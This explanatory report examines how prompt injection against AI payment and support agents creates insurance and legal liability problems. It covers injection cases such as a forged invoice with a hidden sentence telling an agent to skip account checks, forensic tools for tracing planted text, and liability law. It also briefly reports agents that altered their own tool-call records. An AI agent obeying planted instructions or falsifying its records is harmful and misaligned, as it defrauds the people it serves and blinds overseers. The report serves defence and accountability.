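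A company's other controls also affect the cost. A tester records a success when the agent calls the payment tool, but a bank might then reject or recall the transfer. A test can also understate the loss, because it usually ends after one harmful action, while the wholesaler's agent made five payments before anyone noticed. OpenAI warns that results from its deliberately difficult jailbreak tests don't represent ordinary use, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

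The number of planted texts is probably the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. Google's search of public web pages suggests that many agents rarely encounter a competent attack. That could change quickly if criminals found a profitable method. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so a single successful text could raise the risk for many policyholders in the same week, including those using different models.

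Email providers could supply some of the missing data by counting the messages that contain planted instructions and reporting which industries receive them, whether or not any agent obeyed the instructions.

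## Why is it hard to prove that planted text caused the loss?

Counting planted messages would help an insurer estimate how often agents face attacks, but settling a claim requires showing what caused that particular loss. Trout and colleagues consider this the central difficulty with claims involving AI agents, and it remains even when the bank's records are perfectly clear.

### Four questions about one payment

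Suppose the wholesaler's bank statement shows $80,000 going to an account that doesn't belong to Harlow Timber. An investigator has four things to find out:

- what was in the agent's context when it scheduled the payment
- which passage, if any, changed what the agent did
- who put that passage there
- whether the agent would have paid the wrong account anyway

Answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. The mailbox may still hold an invoice with hidden instructions, but that doesn't show that the agent read it. Even if a trace shows that it did, the agent may have ignored the instructions, as recent models do in most tests. An agent can also do serious damage with no planted text, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

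The bank statement can't separate the possible causes, because the same line would appear on it in each of these cases:

| What happened | What the agent had in its context | Evidence that would set the case apart |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's invoice told the agent to use a new account | The invoice, including the instruction | A copy of the invoice as the agent received it |
| Someone altered Harlow's supplier record | An ordinary-looking record with a wrong number | An earlier version of the record and a log of changes |
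| The agent copied the number from another supplier's file | Correct records for both suppliers | The full context, with no false number in it |
| An employee asked for payment to the wrong account | The request, including the number | The employee's exact words |

Knowing who received the money helps a little. If someone recently opened the receiving account under a false name, the agent almost certainly didn't pick the account number by accident. But an employee might have typed it in after a convincing phone call from the thief, with no planted text involved.

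An investigator can focus on the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing an instruction to give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund causes the loss, but the agent has already made the decision by then. An investigator who blamed the payment tool would search the payment software, when the useful evidence is in what the agent read before it decided.

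### Evidence that disappears

The agent pays with its own credentials and permissions, so the bank records an authorised transfer, and an investigator will find no strange login or malicious program.

The agent's log may be incomplete. If it contains only "looked up Harlow Timber" and "paid $80,000", it shows what the agent did but not what it read in between. The wholesaler may not even have the log. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that a customer may have to get the evidence from the agent's provider, which is also the company facing the claim.

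Trout and colleagues note that a web page containing an injection may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates, and the policyholder has no control over it. In a private document collection, the text may still be there, but the same search may return different results. If the wholesaler has added a few hundred files since January, a forged letter that ranked second on the day of the payment may now rank sixth. An investigator who repeated the search could wrongly conclude that the agent never saw the letter.

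The vendor may also have replaced the model in the month or so between the first payment and Harlow's complaint. If the new model resists planted text better, the agent might ignore the forged invoice in a test, and a truthful claim would look false.

An unchanged model can behave differently from one run to the next. Shah explains that the outputs of models on a vendor's shared servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences arise depending on how many requests the server handles together. Some current models don't offer the setting. Rerunning the agent once therefore proves little, whether or not it makes the payment again.

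If an adjuster asks the agent why it paid, it will probably give a fluent answer, but it will write that answer with the planted text still in its context. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked a small 2024 model to cite the passages behind its own wrong answers, and it named only 16% to 22% of the planted ones. GPT-4o, a stronger model from the same year, named 54% to 66% when asked to explain the smaller model's answers, but only 33% to 40% when the planted passages also contained instructions meant to mislead its citations. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can still try to influence the agent's explanation.

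Some agents have interfered with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. An agent doing routine accounting work is a very different case, but an adjuster should still check what an agent reports before relying on it.

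A separate model could read the transcript instead. According to Shah, the best such judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time on a 2025 benchmark. Models have improved a good deal since. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 recent models the records of 62 failed runs and let each model propose one corrected action per run. The best model's corrections raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points but left nearly half of the failures unrepaired. The failures were ordinary mistakes in a simulated back office, where nobody was trying to mislead the models.

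### A replay test

Running the agent again without a passage is a better way to find out whether the passage changed an action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to its state just before the decision, change only the passage, and let the agent continue.

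Suppose a thief's invoice lists a false account number and contains a hidden sentence saying that the agent needn't compare the number with Harlow's record. Specialists rebuild the agent's context and connect it to a dummy payment tool that moves no real money. They run the agent 50 times with the hidden sentence and 50 times without it, leaving the rest of the invoice unchanged. The agent pays the false account in 46 runs with the sentence and 2 runs without it.

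The excess fraction is the share of the payments that needed the sentence:

excess fraction = (rate with − rate without) / rate with = (0.92 − 0.04) / 0.92 ≈ 0.96

About 2 of the 46 payments made with the sentence would have happened anyway, which leaves 44, or 96%, that depended on it. The true share could be slightly higher if the sentence also prevented a few payments, though that seems unlikely here. Chance adds more uncertainty, because with only 50 runs of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 83% to 99%.

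The 96% is the probability that this payment would not have happened without the sentence, not the share of the $80,000 that the sentence caused. It measures causation only if several assumptions hold.

**The replay must match the original run**, with the same model version, instructions, tools and other context as on the day of the payment. This is hard to do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied 24 states of a simulated environment, with no language model involved, and restarted each copy several times. Restarts of the same copy always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed occasionally, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The copies had left out the position of the random-number generator that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

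Replays can therefore be consistent and still be wrong, so investigators need to compare them with the recorded run. The final outcome never differed in those experiments, so the mismatches may matter less to an adjuster who only needs to know whether a payment went out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such mismatches would affect a language model.

**Only the passage should change.** In the earlier example with Harlow's bank details, a forged letter displaced the office note about checking new details from the top two search results. If an investigator deletes the letter and searches again, the note returns, and the agent may refuse to pay because of it. Deleting the letter is the right way to find out what would have happened without the thief. To find out whether the model relied on the letter itself, the investigator should replace it with neutral text of the same length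 and change nothing else.

It also matters where the investigator restarts the agent. If the agent saved the false number in its notes after the first payment, removing the letter before the third payment would change very little. The investigator would have to restart it before the first payment, or remove both the letter and the notes.

**Restarting must not change the result.** To account for this, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action through the same restart process and subtracted its success rate, much as a drug trial subtracts the effect of a placebo. They also discarded runs with unstable outcomes, which removed 40 of 143 candidates. If real claims behave similarly, some will involve actions that the agent takes on one attempt and not on the next, and even a perfect replay would leave it uncertain whether planted text caused the loss.

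The investigator should choose which passage to test and define the agent action in question before seeing the results, because someone who tests hundreds of passages will find a few that seem to matter just by chance.

Even a sound test measures only the effect of the hidden sentence, not everything the thief did. The two payments made without the sentence also went to the thief, because the invoice still contained the false account number. The sentence was needed for about 96% of the payments, and the invoice as a whole for practically all of them. That difference could decide a claim if the policy covered prompt injection but not false invoices.

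### Finding the passage

A replay test needs a suspected passage to remove, and an agent's context may contain hundreds of passages. Investigators can remove them one at a time and see whether the action changes, but this misses the cause when two passages are each enough to produce the action. If a forged letter and a note in the agent's memory both contain the false account number, removing either one has no effect, so neither appears to be the cause.

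TracLLM, the tool that Wang and Zou's team built, can deal with this by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The tool adds passages in different orders and calculates how much each one raises the model's probability of producing the output. With the letter and the note, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each averages one half. To save time, TracLLM scores groups of passages, discards the low-scoring groups and splits the rest until only single passages remain.

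The researchers tested TracLLM on long documents into which they had inserted an instruction five times. It found 77% to 84% of the affected passages, while removing passages one at a time found only 13% to 18%. TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes per answer, which is slow for a chatbot but fast for an insurance claim. Its main weakness is that it also flags harmless passages. When a poisoned collection supplied only one planted text, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, but it always flagged five passages, so most of them were harmless.

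*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that reflect how strongly each piece of the output draws on each piece of the input. In one comparison, 95% of the passages it identified were planted, and it found 95% of the planted passages. TracLLM scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds. However, vendors of closed models don't normally give investigators these weights, so the investigator has to run the text through a small open model and use its weights. The other side's expert would surely object that this shows which passage would have influenced the substitute, not which one influenced the model the agent used.

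Other tools search a whole document collection for the texts behind a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which fetches the top passages and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It removes those that do and searches again until it has enough harmless ones. In the paper's tests, it classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly.

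Some of the same researchers then tested RAGForensics against more attacks, and it did much worse. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that under one attack it missed 79% of the poisoned texts in one collection and 87% in another, because instructions in those texts misled the model judging them. Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, scores each passage on its similarity to the question, its closeness in meaning and its effect on the answer. It classified at least 97% of the texts correctly in the same two collections, for less than a tenth of a cent per question.

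These results are impressive, but most of the experiments used 2024 models that answered questions. The actions of an agent that makes payments over several weeks are harder to reconstruct. The tools also start from an output that someone has already identified as wrong, and the two RAG tools rely on users to report it honestly. A policyholder with $400,000 at stake has more reason to distort the facts than a user who clicks a feedback button.

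A bigger limitation is that tracing tools find text that influenced the answer, whether or not anyone planted it. RAGForensics prompts its judging model to ignore whether the answer is correct. If a clerk had mistyped Harlow's account number, such a tool might flag the record as readily as a forged one. RAGForensics does have a useful check for errors made by the model itself. It removes the suspect texts and runs the question again, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it rules out poisoning as the cause.

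*PromptLocate* (2025) describes a tool for finding planted instructions. It divides a contaminated document into segments and searches them for instructions and for data that doesn't fit its surroundings. The tool would suit the invoice with the hidden sentence. Wang and Geng's team point out that it wouldn't work against planted facts, so it would probably miss the forged letter.

### From the passage to its author

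*Who Taught the Lie?* presents RAGOrigin, a method that identifies poisoned texts but not the people who planted them. Suppose RAGOrigin picks out the forged letter in the supplier files, and the file system shows that an accounts clerk uploaded it. The clerk may have written the letter, filed an email attachment in good faith, or had their password stolen, and the letter's wording would be the same in each case.

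Text from outside is also hard to trace to its author, since a thief may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Wording is weak evidence of who wrote the text, because attackers copy from one another and from published research. The Cline attacker apparently took the method from a researcher's test project, so a close match could lead an investigator to whoever published a technique instead of the attacker who used it. In the Grok case, a public ledger showed which wallet received the money, but not who owned that wallet.

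To identify the author, an investigator needs ordinary evidence such as login records, email routing data, the document's edit history and the name on the receiving bank account. Tracing the money will often work better than studying the text. The investigator may never learn the author's name, but evidence of whether the author was inside or outside the company could still affect the claim. The author's intent needs separate proof. Alibaba Cloud, for example, described the instructions it sent to customers' agents as a security measure.

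### The records a claim would need

Almost all the work of proving that planted text caused a loss depends on records the policyholder must keep beforehand. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls, a history of software versions, and records of where data came from. Without these records, they warn, an adjuster has "little more than the policyholder's own narrative".

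The most valuable record would be the exact text that the model behind the wholesaler's agent received before each payment, including the passages the agent's searches returned. A replay would also require the model's version and settings, the instructions in force that day, the results from each tool, and the contents of the agent's memory. Dated copies of supplier records would show when an account number changed. The wholesaler should store all this where the agent can't alter it, and would also have to protect it from theft because it would contain confidential data.

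Trout and colleagues also want companies to keep safety test results from before deployment and records of near misses. An adjuster could then compare the loss with what the company expected and the precautions it had promised to take.

If a policy excluded losses caused by a vendor's underlying model, the adjuster would also have to separate the model's fault from that of the software around it. Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same prompts to the model on its own, and checking whether retrieved documents or badly written system instructions contributed. They doubt that examining the model's internal activity will settle such questions soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable those methods are and vendors are reluctant to give the necessary access.

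They also recommend a root-cause report that covers the system's design, the outside conditions and the agent's own errors. For the wholesaler, these might be an agent with unrestricted payment powers, a forged letter, and the agent's failure to compare two account numbers. All three could be present at once, and a report that listed only prompt injection would omit the other two.

Few claims will justify a full forensic investigation. The wholesaler's policy has a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent payment instructions, so neither side would sensibly spend $150,000 on experts. Companies may also be reluctant to investigate, because the log that proves an injection might also show that someone ignored warnings about it. Trout and colleagues report signs from cyber insurance that firms suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

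### Judging claims by fixed rules

Hua and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not asking why the agent acted. In their system, an agent's provider makes a precise promise, such as that the agent will send money only to accounts on a fixed list, and sets aside a deposit. Software records every tool call and, after each one, sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far, which makes later changes detectable. If the user makes a claim, an independent verifier checks the record against the fingerprints and determines whether the promise was broken. If it was, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit.

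The user also receives the payment if the provider's record is missing or altered. This gives the provider a strong reason to keep good records, but it also means a payment doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong.

The researchers tested the rules on three sets of recorded runs. They then changed how agents recorded information in two of the sets, for example by storing a user's approval as a separate entry instead of leaving it in the conversation.

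| Test set | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks using planted text) | 427 | 93.4% | not retested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figure for better records includes AgentDojo's original result. The rules also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with better records. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied the address. The address wasn't on the approved list, so the rule flagged the email as a breach, though a human adjuster would quickly have seen that it was legitimate.

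The AgentDojo result is the most relevant to planted text, and it is very good. The rule only checks whether the recipient is on the approved list, so it doesn't need to recognise an injection. But if the wholesaler built its list of approved accounts from the supplier files, a thief who altered Harlow's record would also alter the list, and the payment would go through. The wholesaler should therefore keep the list separate from the agent's documents.

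The comparison with human judgment is limited evidence that the system's verdicts are reliable. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, Hua and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to label which runs contained violations. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each set and settled their disagreements. The majority vote matched their labels on 27 of the 30 τ³-bench runs and 24 of the 30 ClawsBench runs. But the people found five violations in the ClawsBench sample and the vote identified only one of them, so most of the agreement came from runs without violations. The comparison also tested the labels used to score the system, not the system's own verdicts. How often the system would agree with an experienced claims adjuster remains unknown.

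In one test, the provider deleted a forbidden action before submitting its record. The claim succeeded only when the user had a signed fingerprint. Recording with these fingerprints added less than a tenth of a second to each tool call, so the delay is a poor excuse for not keeping such records. The system depends on the provider having installed the recording software honestly.

Fixed rules can also help to value a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) converts traces into expected claims and multiplies each by an attribution factor, which is lower when a loss would be harder to tie to the agent's actions. An expected claim of $100,000 with a factor of 0.7 would count as $70,000. Experts who reviewed 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 unchanged. Such a discount makes sense when an insurer is pricing many policies together, but it can't settle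 the wholesaler's claim because it doesn't show whether planted text caused this payment.

Paying regardless of the cause also creates an opportunity for fraud. A user could plant text in their own documents, wait for the agent to break a promise, and collect. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even under attack and the provider has agreed to pay if it doesn't. An ordinary insurer can't accept it, because it covers only accidental losses.

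An insurer could still use the idea by covering any payment to an account outside a protected list, unless the policyholder arranged it. The wholesaler would then be paid without proving which sentence changed the agent's behaviour. The insurer would need that proof only if it wanted to recover the money from someone else.

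## Who is legally responsible when an outsider planted the instruction?

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets only the rights the policyholder had, so if the wholesaler couldn't have sued the company that built its agent, its insurer can't either.

The wholesaler could sue or be sued. It is the victim of the thief who took $400,000, but Harlow Timber can still demand payment for its timber, and customers could sue if the agent leaked their details. There is very little case law on such disputes. No court or regulator appears to have published a decision about an injected agent by early December 2026, though some disputes may have been settled privately. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes US courts as only beginning to decide who is legally responsible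 for harm caused by autonomous AI. Its main example is PocketOS, which recovered its data from backups the agent hadn't reached.

### The attacker

The thief is the easiest party to blame, and the wholesaler could sue for fraud or for the return of its money, but a thief is usually the hardest party to collect from. Fraud traditionally meant deceiving a person, so a thief might argue that there was no fraud because only a machine read the planted text. England dealt with this argument in the Fraud Act 2006, which allows a false statement to count even if it was submitted to a system that responds to communications without human involvement.

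In practice, the thief's best defence is to stay anonymous. The Grok attacker had reportedly been identified before offering a refund. An insurer will probably recover more by asking banks to freeze the receiving account in the first few days than by suing anyone.

### The firm that deployed the agent

People harmed by an agent will usually sue the deployer, the firm that put the agent into use, because they know its name and often have a contract with it. The deployer can then consider its own claim against the developer, as Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* explains.

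Harlow has a contract claim because the wholesaler bought timber and hasn't paid for it, and paying a thief doesn't normally settle the debt. The wholesaler's best defence would be that Harlow made the theft possible, for example by letting someone take over its mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had sent about $736,000 to thieves who had broken into the seller's email. A US appeals court overturned a ruling for the seller and sent the case back to determine which side could better have prevented the fraud. If the wholesaler's agent ignored a warning sign, a court would presumably count that against the wholesaler.

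Customers whose details leaked could rely on data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. *Update 46 who is actually accountable*, from the security newsletter secureagentics, treats the deployer as the controller. On that reading, the deployer must report the breach if planted text makes an AI support agent email a customer's medical history to a stranger. A newsletter isn't a legal authority, but this reading fits the regulation.

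A controller can avoid paying compensation by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The EU's Court of Justice considered this defence in December 2023, after hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove poor security, but that the controller must show its security was adequate. The controller also can't avoid liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. According to DataGuard's *New ECJ rulings on data protection*, people who fear that their stolen data will end up on the dark net must still prove that they have suffered damage as a result.

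Other claimants will probably turn to negligence, which means carelessly causing harm that the defendant should have foreseen. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) explains that US plaintiffs favour negligence claims because no comprehensive federal law gives them a right to sue over AI harms. The deployer has a strong defence when the harm is purely financial, because many courts won't award negligence damages for such harm unless the parties had some special relationship.

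### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

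In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss through reasonable reliance on the answer. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

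Courts will probably also reject the defence that a company's AI is responsible for its own actions. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the tribunal's decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the decision is a weak precedent, partly because it didn't come from a court, as Business Law Today points out. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "low-level" and thinks the tribunal analysed the problem superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an Air Canada employee represented the airline, and nobody explained how the chatbot worked.

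For injection claims, the more important limit is that Air Canada's website contradicted itself without any outsider tampering. A deployer whose agent obeyed a criminal's text could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the criminal got around its precautions. Air Canada's chatbot also only gave information, whereas the wholesaler's agent made payments.

A claimant might instead argue by analogy with agency law, which holds employers liable for what their staff do within their authority. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI agents, but warns that tort and agency law vary across the US.

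*Moffatt* may be most useful to insurers for how the tribunal treated missing evidence. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline didn't produce the terms it relied on. The airline also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped it. A deployer that can't produce its agent's trace could face a similar inference.

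### Is a deployer negligent if nobody can stop the attack?

The case against the deployer starts with foreseeability. Abungu (2026), writing mainly about physical injury, calls this "a vexing question" when an autonomous agent causes the harm directly. The question is easier to answer for prompt injection, because a firm can foresee that someone will plant instructions without predicting the exact words. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, records that OpenAI disclosed a remaining risk of prompt injection in its Operator agent in January 2025. OWASP had ranked the attack first on its list by then, and in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that firms can only reduce the risk. Och adds that something unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next. A firm that let its agent make unlimited payments in 2026 therefore did so after public warnings.

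The deployer can reply that no product it could have bought would have removed the risk. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and a May 2026 paper is titled *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Negligence law requires only reasonable care. If every successful attack proved negligence, deployers would in effect be liable without fault.

That reply is convincing about the choice of model but much less so about permissions. In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

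B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is its size. As an invented example, suppose the wholesaler faces a 2% chance each year of losing $400,000 to a forged account number, which is an expected loss of $8,000 a year. Phoning suppliers about changed bank details would prevent 90% of that expected loss, and having an employee check every invoice would prevent all of it.

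| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier about each change of bank details (40 calls at $15) | $600 | $7,200 |
| Have an employee check every invoice (24,000 at $3) | $72,000 | $8,000 |

Although nobody could have made the wholesaler's agent immune to planted instructions, the wholesaler looks careless if it skipped the phone calls, but not if it skipped the full check. Courts seldom do this arithmetic openly, but they often reason this way. The argument is weaker against a small firm that bought a ready-made agent and never chose its permissions.

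### The agent's developer and the model provider

The wholesaler probably bought its agent from a software developer, which bought access to a model from another company. The wholesaler's best claim against the developer is under their contract, especially if the developer promised a safeguard that didn't work, such as a check that payees are approved. The developer's strongest defence is that the wholesaler misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the industry already expects such disputes. The defence should succeed if the wholesaler switched off an approval step, but not if the developer delivered the agent with unlimited payment powers and no way to restrict them.

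A payment can also involve a bank, a payment company and suppliers of data. The UK law firm Ashfords warns in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that each may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the customer with contracts that all place responsibility on someone else. It recommends that the contracts state who checks the agent's authority, who watches for suspicious behaviour, who keeps the records and who bears the losses. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says there is no guidance on dividing liability when an agent is involved, and suggests that the parties agree on loss-sharing and indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses or legal claims).

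The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 indemnified customers against certain claims of intellectual property infringement, but not against losses caused by planted text. Both companies supplied their services "as is" and generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and providers revise their standard ones, so an insurer needs the terms that applied to the customer on the day of the loss. If the developer bought the model access, the wholesaler may have no contract with the provider.

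Without a contract, the wholesaler would have to sue the provider for negligence. Ramakrishnan defends using negligence law to govern developers of general-purpose models, but focuses mainly on physical injury. A provider facing a claim for stolen money could say that the loss was purely financial, that it had warned about injection, and that someone else gave the agent access to a bank account. A claim would be stronger if the defendant had ignored a specific flaw. Cline, for example, didn't act on a detailed report for 39 days. A developer sued on facts like those couldn't defend itself by arguing that prompt injection is generally hard to prevent.

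### Does the EU's Product Liability Directive reach business losses?

Under product liability law, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The EU's revised rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text before it was corrected in May 2026. Member states have to pass their own laws to implement the rules. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished.

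The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Under its introductory notes, this includes AI systems that run in the cloud, and a security vulnerability can make a product defective. Several of the directive's rules would help a victim of prompt injection. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because an outsider exploited the vulnerability, and it can't limit its liability to the victim by contract. A court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

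A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but that will be difficult for such a well-known weakness. A better defence would be that, because the weakness is well known, the public isn't entitled to expect complete resistance to planted text. Under the directive's notes, however, warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, which limits that argument.

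But the directive compensates only natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| What planted text makes an agent do | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Delete a person's family photos, with no free way to restore them | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Delete a company's order records | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Send a person's savings to a thief | Not by itself, because the loss is purely economic |
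| Leak a person's medical records | Not by itself; data protection law applies |
| Send $400,000 of the wholesaler's money to a thief | No, because the victim is a company and the loss is purely economic |

The wholesaler therefore gains nothing from the directive, and neither does an insurer that pays its claim. Data that a self-employed person uses partly for work is also excluded. The directive matters more to insurers that cover developers of consumer agents, because customers could use it to sue those developers. It also allows an insurer that has compensated a person to bring that person's claim.

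### The owner of the page or database

The altered supplier record was in the wholesaler's own files, so the wholesaler is both the database owner and the deployer. Bunq was in a similar position because its own assistant read text a stranger had written in its payment records.

If the text was on someone else's website, the wholesaler might claim that the owner negligently left it there. The owner's best defence is that a stranger wrote it. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts. EU law also gives hosts a conditional exemption from liability, which they can lose if they know about illegal content and don't remove it. Product liability is also unlikely to help the wholesaler because, according to the directive's notes, information isn't a product.

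An owner that wrote the text itself can't use these defences. Alibaba Cloud sent instructions to its customers' agents through its own tool, so a customer who suffered a loss could have sued under their contract. Alibaba would presumably have argued that it was trying to stop automated abuse.

### Was the payment authorised?

The wholesaler may have a better chance of getting its money back from its bank, because payment law often requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. Ashurst explains that under PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank would argue that the wholesaler consented by connecting its agent and permitting it to make payments, while the wholesaler would argue that it consented only to paying Harlow and the money went to a thief.

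Ashfords thinks the real issue is whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, and lists an agent misled by manipulated online content among the difficult cases. But the bank also has a simpler defence that would probably succeed under the present rules, because PSD2 generally treats a payment as correctly executed if it went to the account number in the order, even if that number was wrong.

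A new EU payments regulation is unlikely to help the wholesaler. A European Parliament committee approved it in May 2026 (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so not before 2028. According to the law firm Freshfields, the regulation keeps the duty to refund unauthorised payments and adds rules on impersonation fraud, but the new rules protect consumers.

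In the UK, banks must reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a payment. Freshfields (2026) suggests regulators might treat fraudulent payments by agents in a similar way. Pinsent Masons expects regulators will need to extend the reimbursement scheme to cover agents manipulated by prompt injection. In its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, the UK government asked whether the rules on consent and unauthorised payments need updating for agents.

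US law is tougher on businesses. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted to govern bank transfers between businesses, a payment order can bind the customer even if nobody authorised it, provided the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The order doesn't bind the customer if it can prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. The wholesaler had entrusted its agent with payments. Its lawyers might argue that software isn't a "someone", but bringing that case would be risky.

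US consumers have stronger protection under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but its definition of an unauthorised transfer generally excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave access to. A bank could argue that this exclusion also covers an AI agent that had the customer's login.

Written limits on the agent's authority would help in any of these disputes. The law firm Osborne Clarke recommends "bounded delegation", in which explicit rules and records define what an agent may do. If the bank had agreed to pay only listed accounts, the wholesaler could show that paying any other account broke their agreement.

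### What an insurer could get back

Suppose the wholesaler's insurer treats the five payments as one loss and pays the $100,000 sublimit, and the wholesaler bears the remaining $300,000. The bank later recalls the last payment of $80,000, and the developer pays $12,000, the most its contract allows. The insurer and the wholesaler then have to divide $92,000.

| Rule for dividing the money | Insurer receives | Wholesaler receives |
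|---|---|---|
| Policyholder first | $0 | $92,000 |
| In proportion to each party's loss | $23,000 | $69,000 |
| Insurer first | $92,000 | $0 |

Many US states give priority to the policyholder unless the policy says otherwise. An insurer expecting to recover the full $92,000 could therefore receive nothing.

The developer's cap also makes a lawsuit hard to justify. Having an expert replay the agent's decision could easily cost more than $12,000, and the insurer would still have to prove that a fault in the product caused the payment. The insurer would do better to read the developer's contract before selling the policy. If the wholesaler has already agreed not to sue the developer, or to accept a year's fees as full compensation, those terms usually limit what the insurer can recover after a theft.

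## Which insurance policies would respond to which losses?

The wholesaler may recover very little by suing whoever caused a loss, so it will probably depend on its own insurance. It is likely to hold several policies, each for a different kind of loss. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology involved. The same planted sentence can therefore lead to a leaked customer list and a stolen payment, and the two losses can fall under different insurers' policies.

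### Eight kinds of loss

Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of security and privacy failures, such as investigation, recovery, lost income, and claims from people whose data leaked. Crime insurance pays for money and property stolen from the policyholder. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance protects firms that sell technology when a client claims that a faulty product or service cost it money. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers a company's managers when someone sues them over how they ran it.

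The table shows where each loss usually belongs, though individual policies differ.

| Loss | Cyber | Crime | Technology E&O | General liability | D&O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of private data | Main cover | No | If a client sues a technology firm | Rarely | If investors sue |
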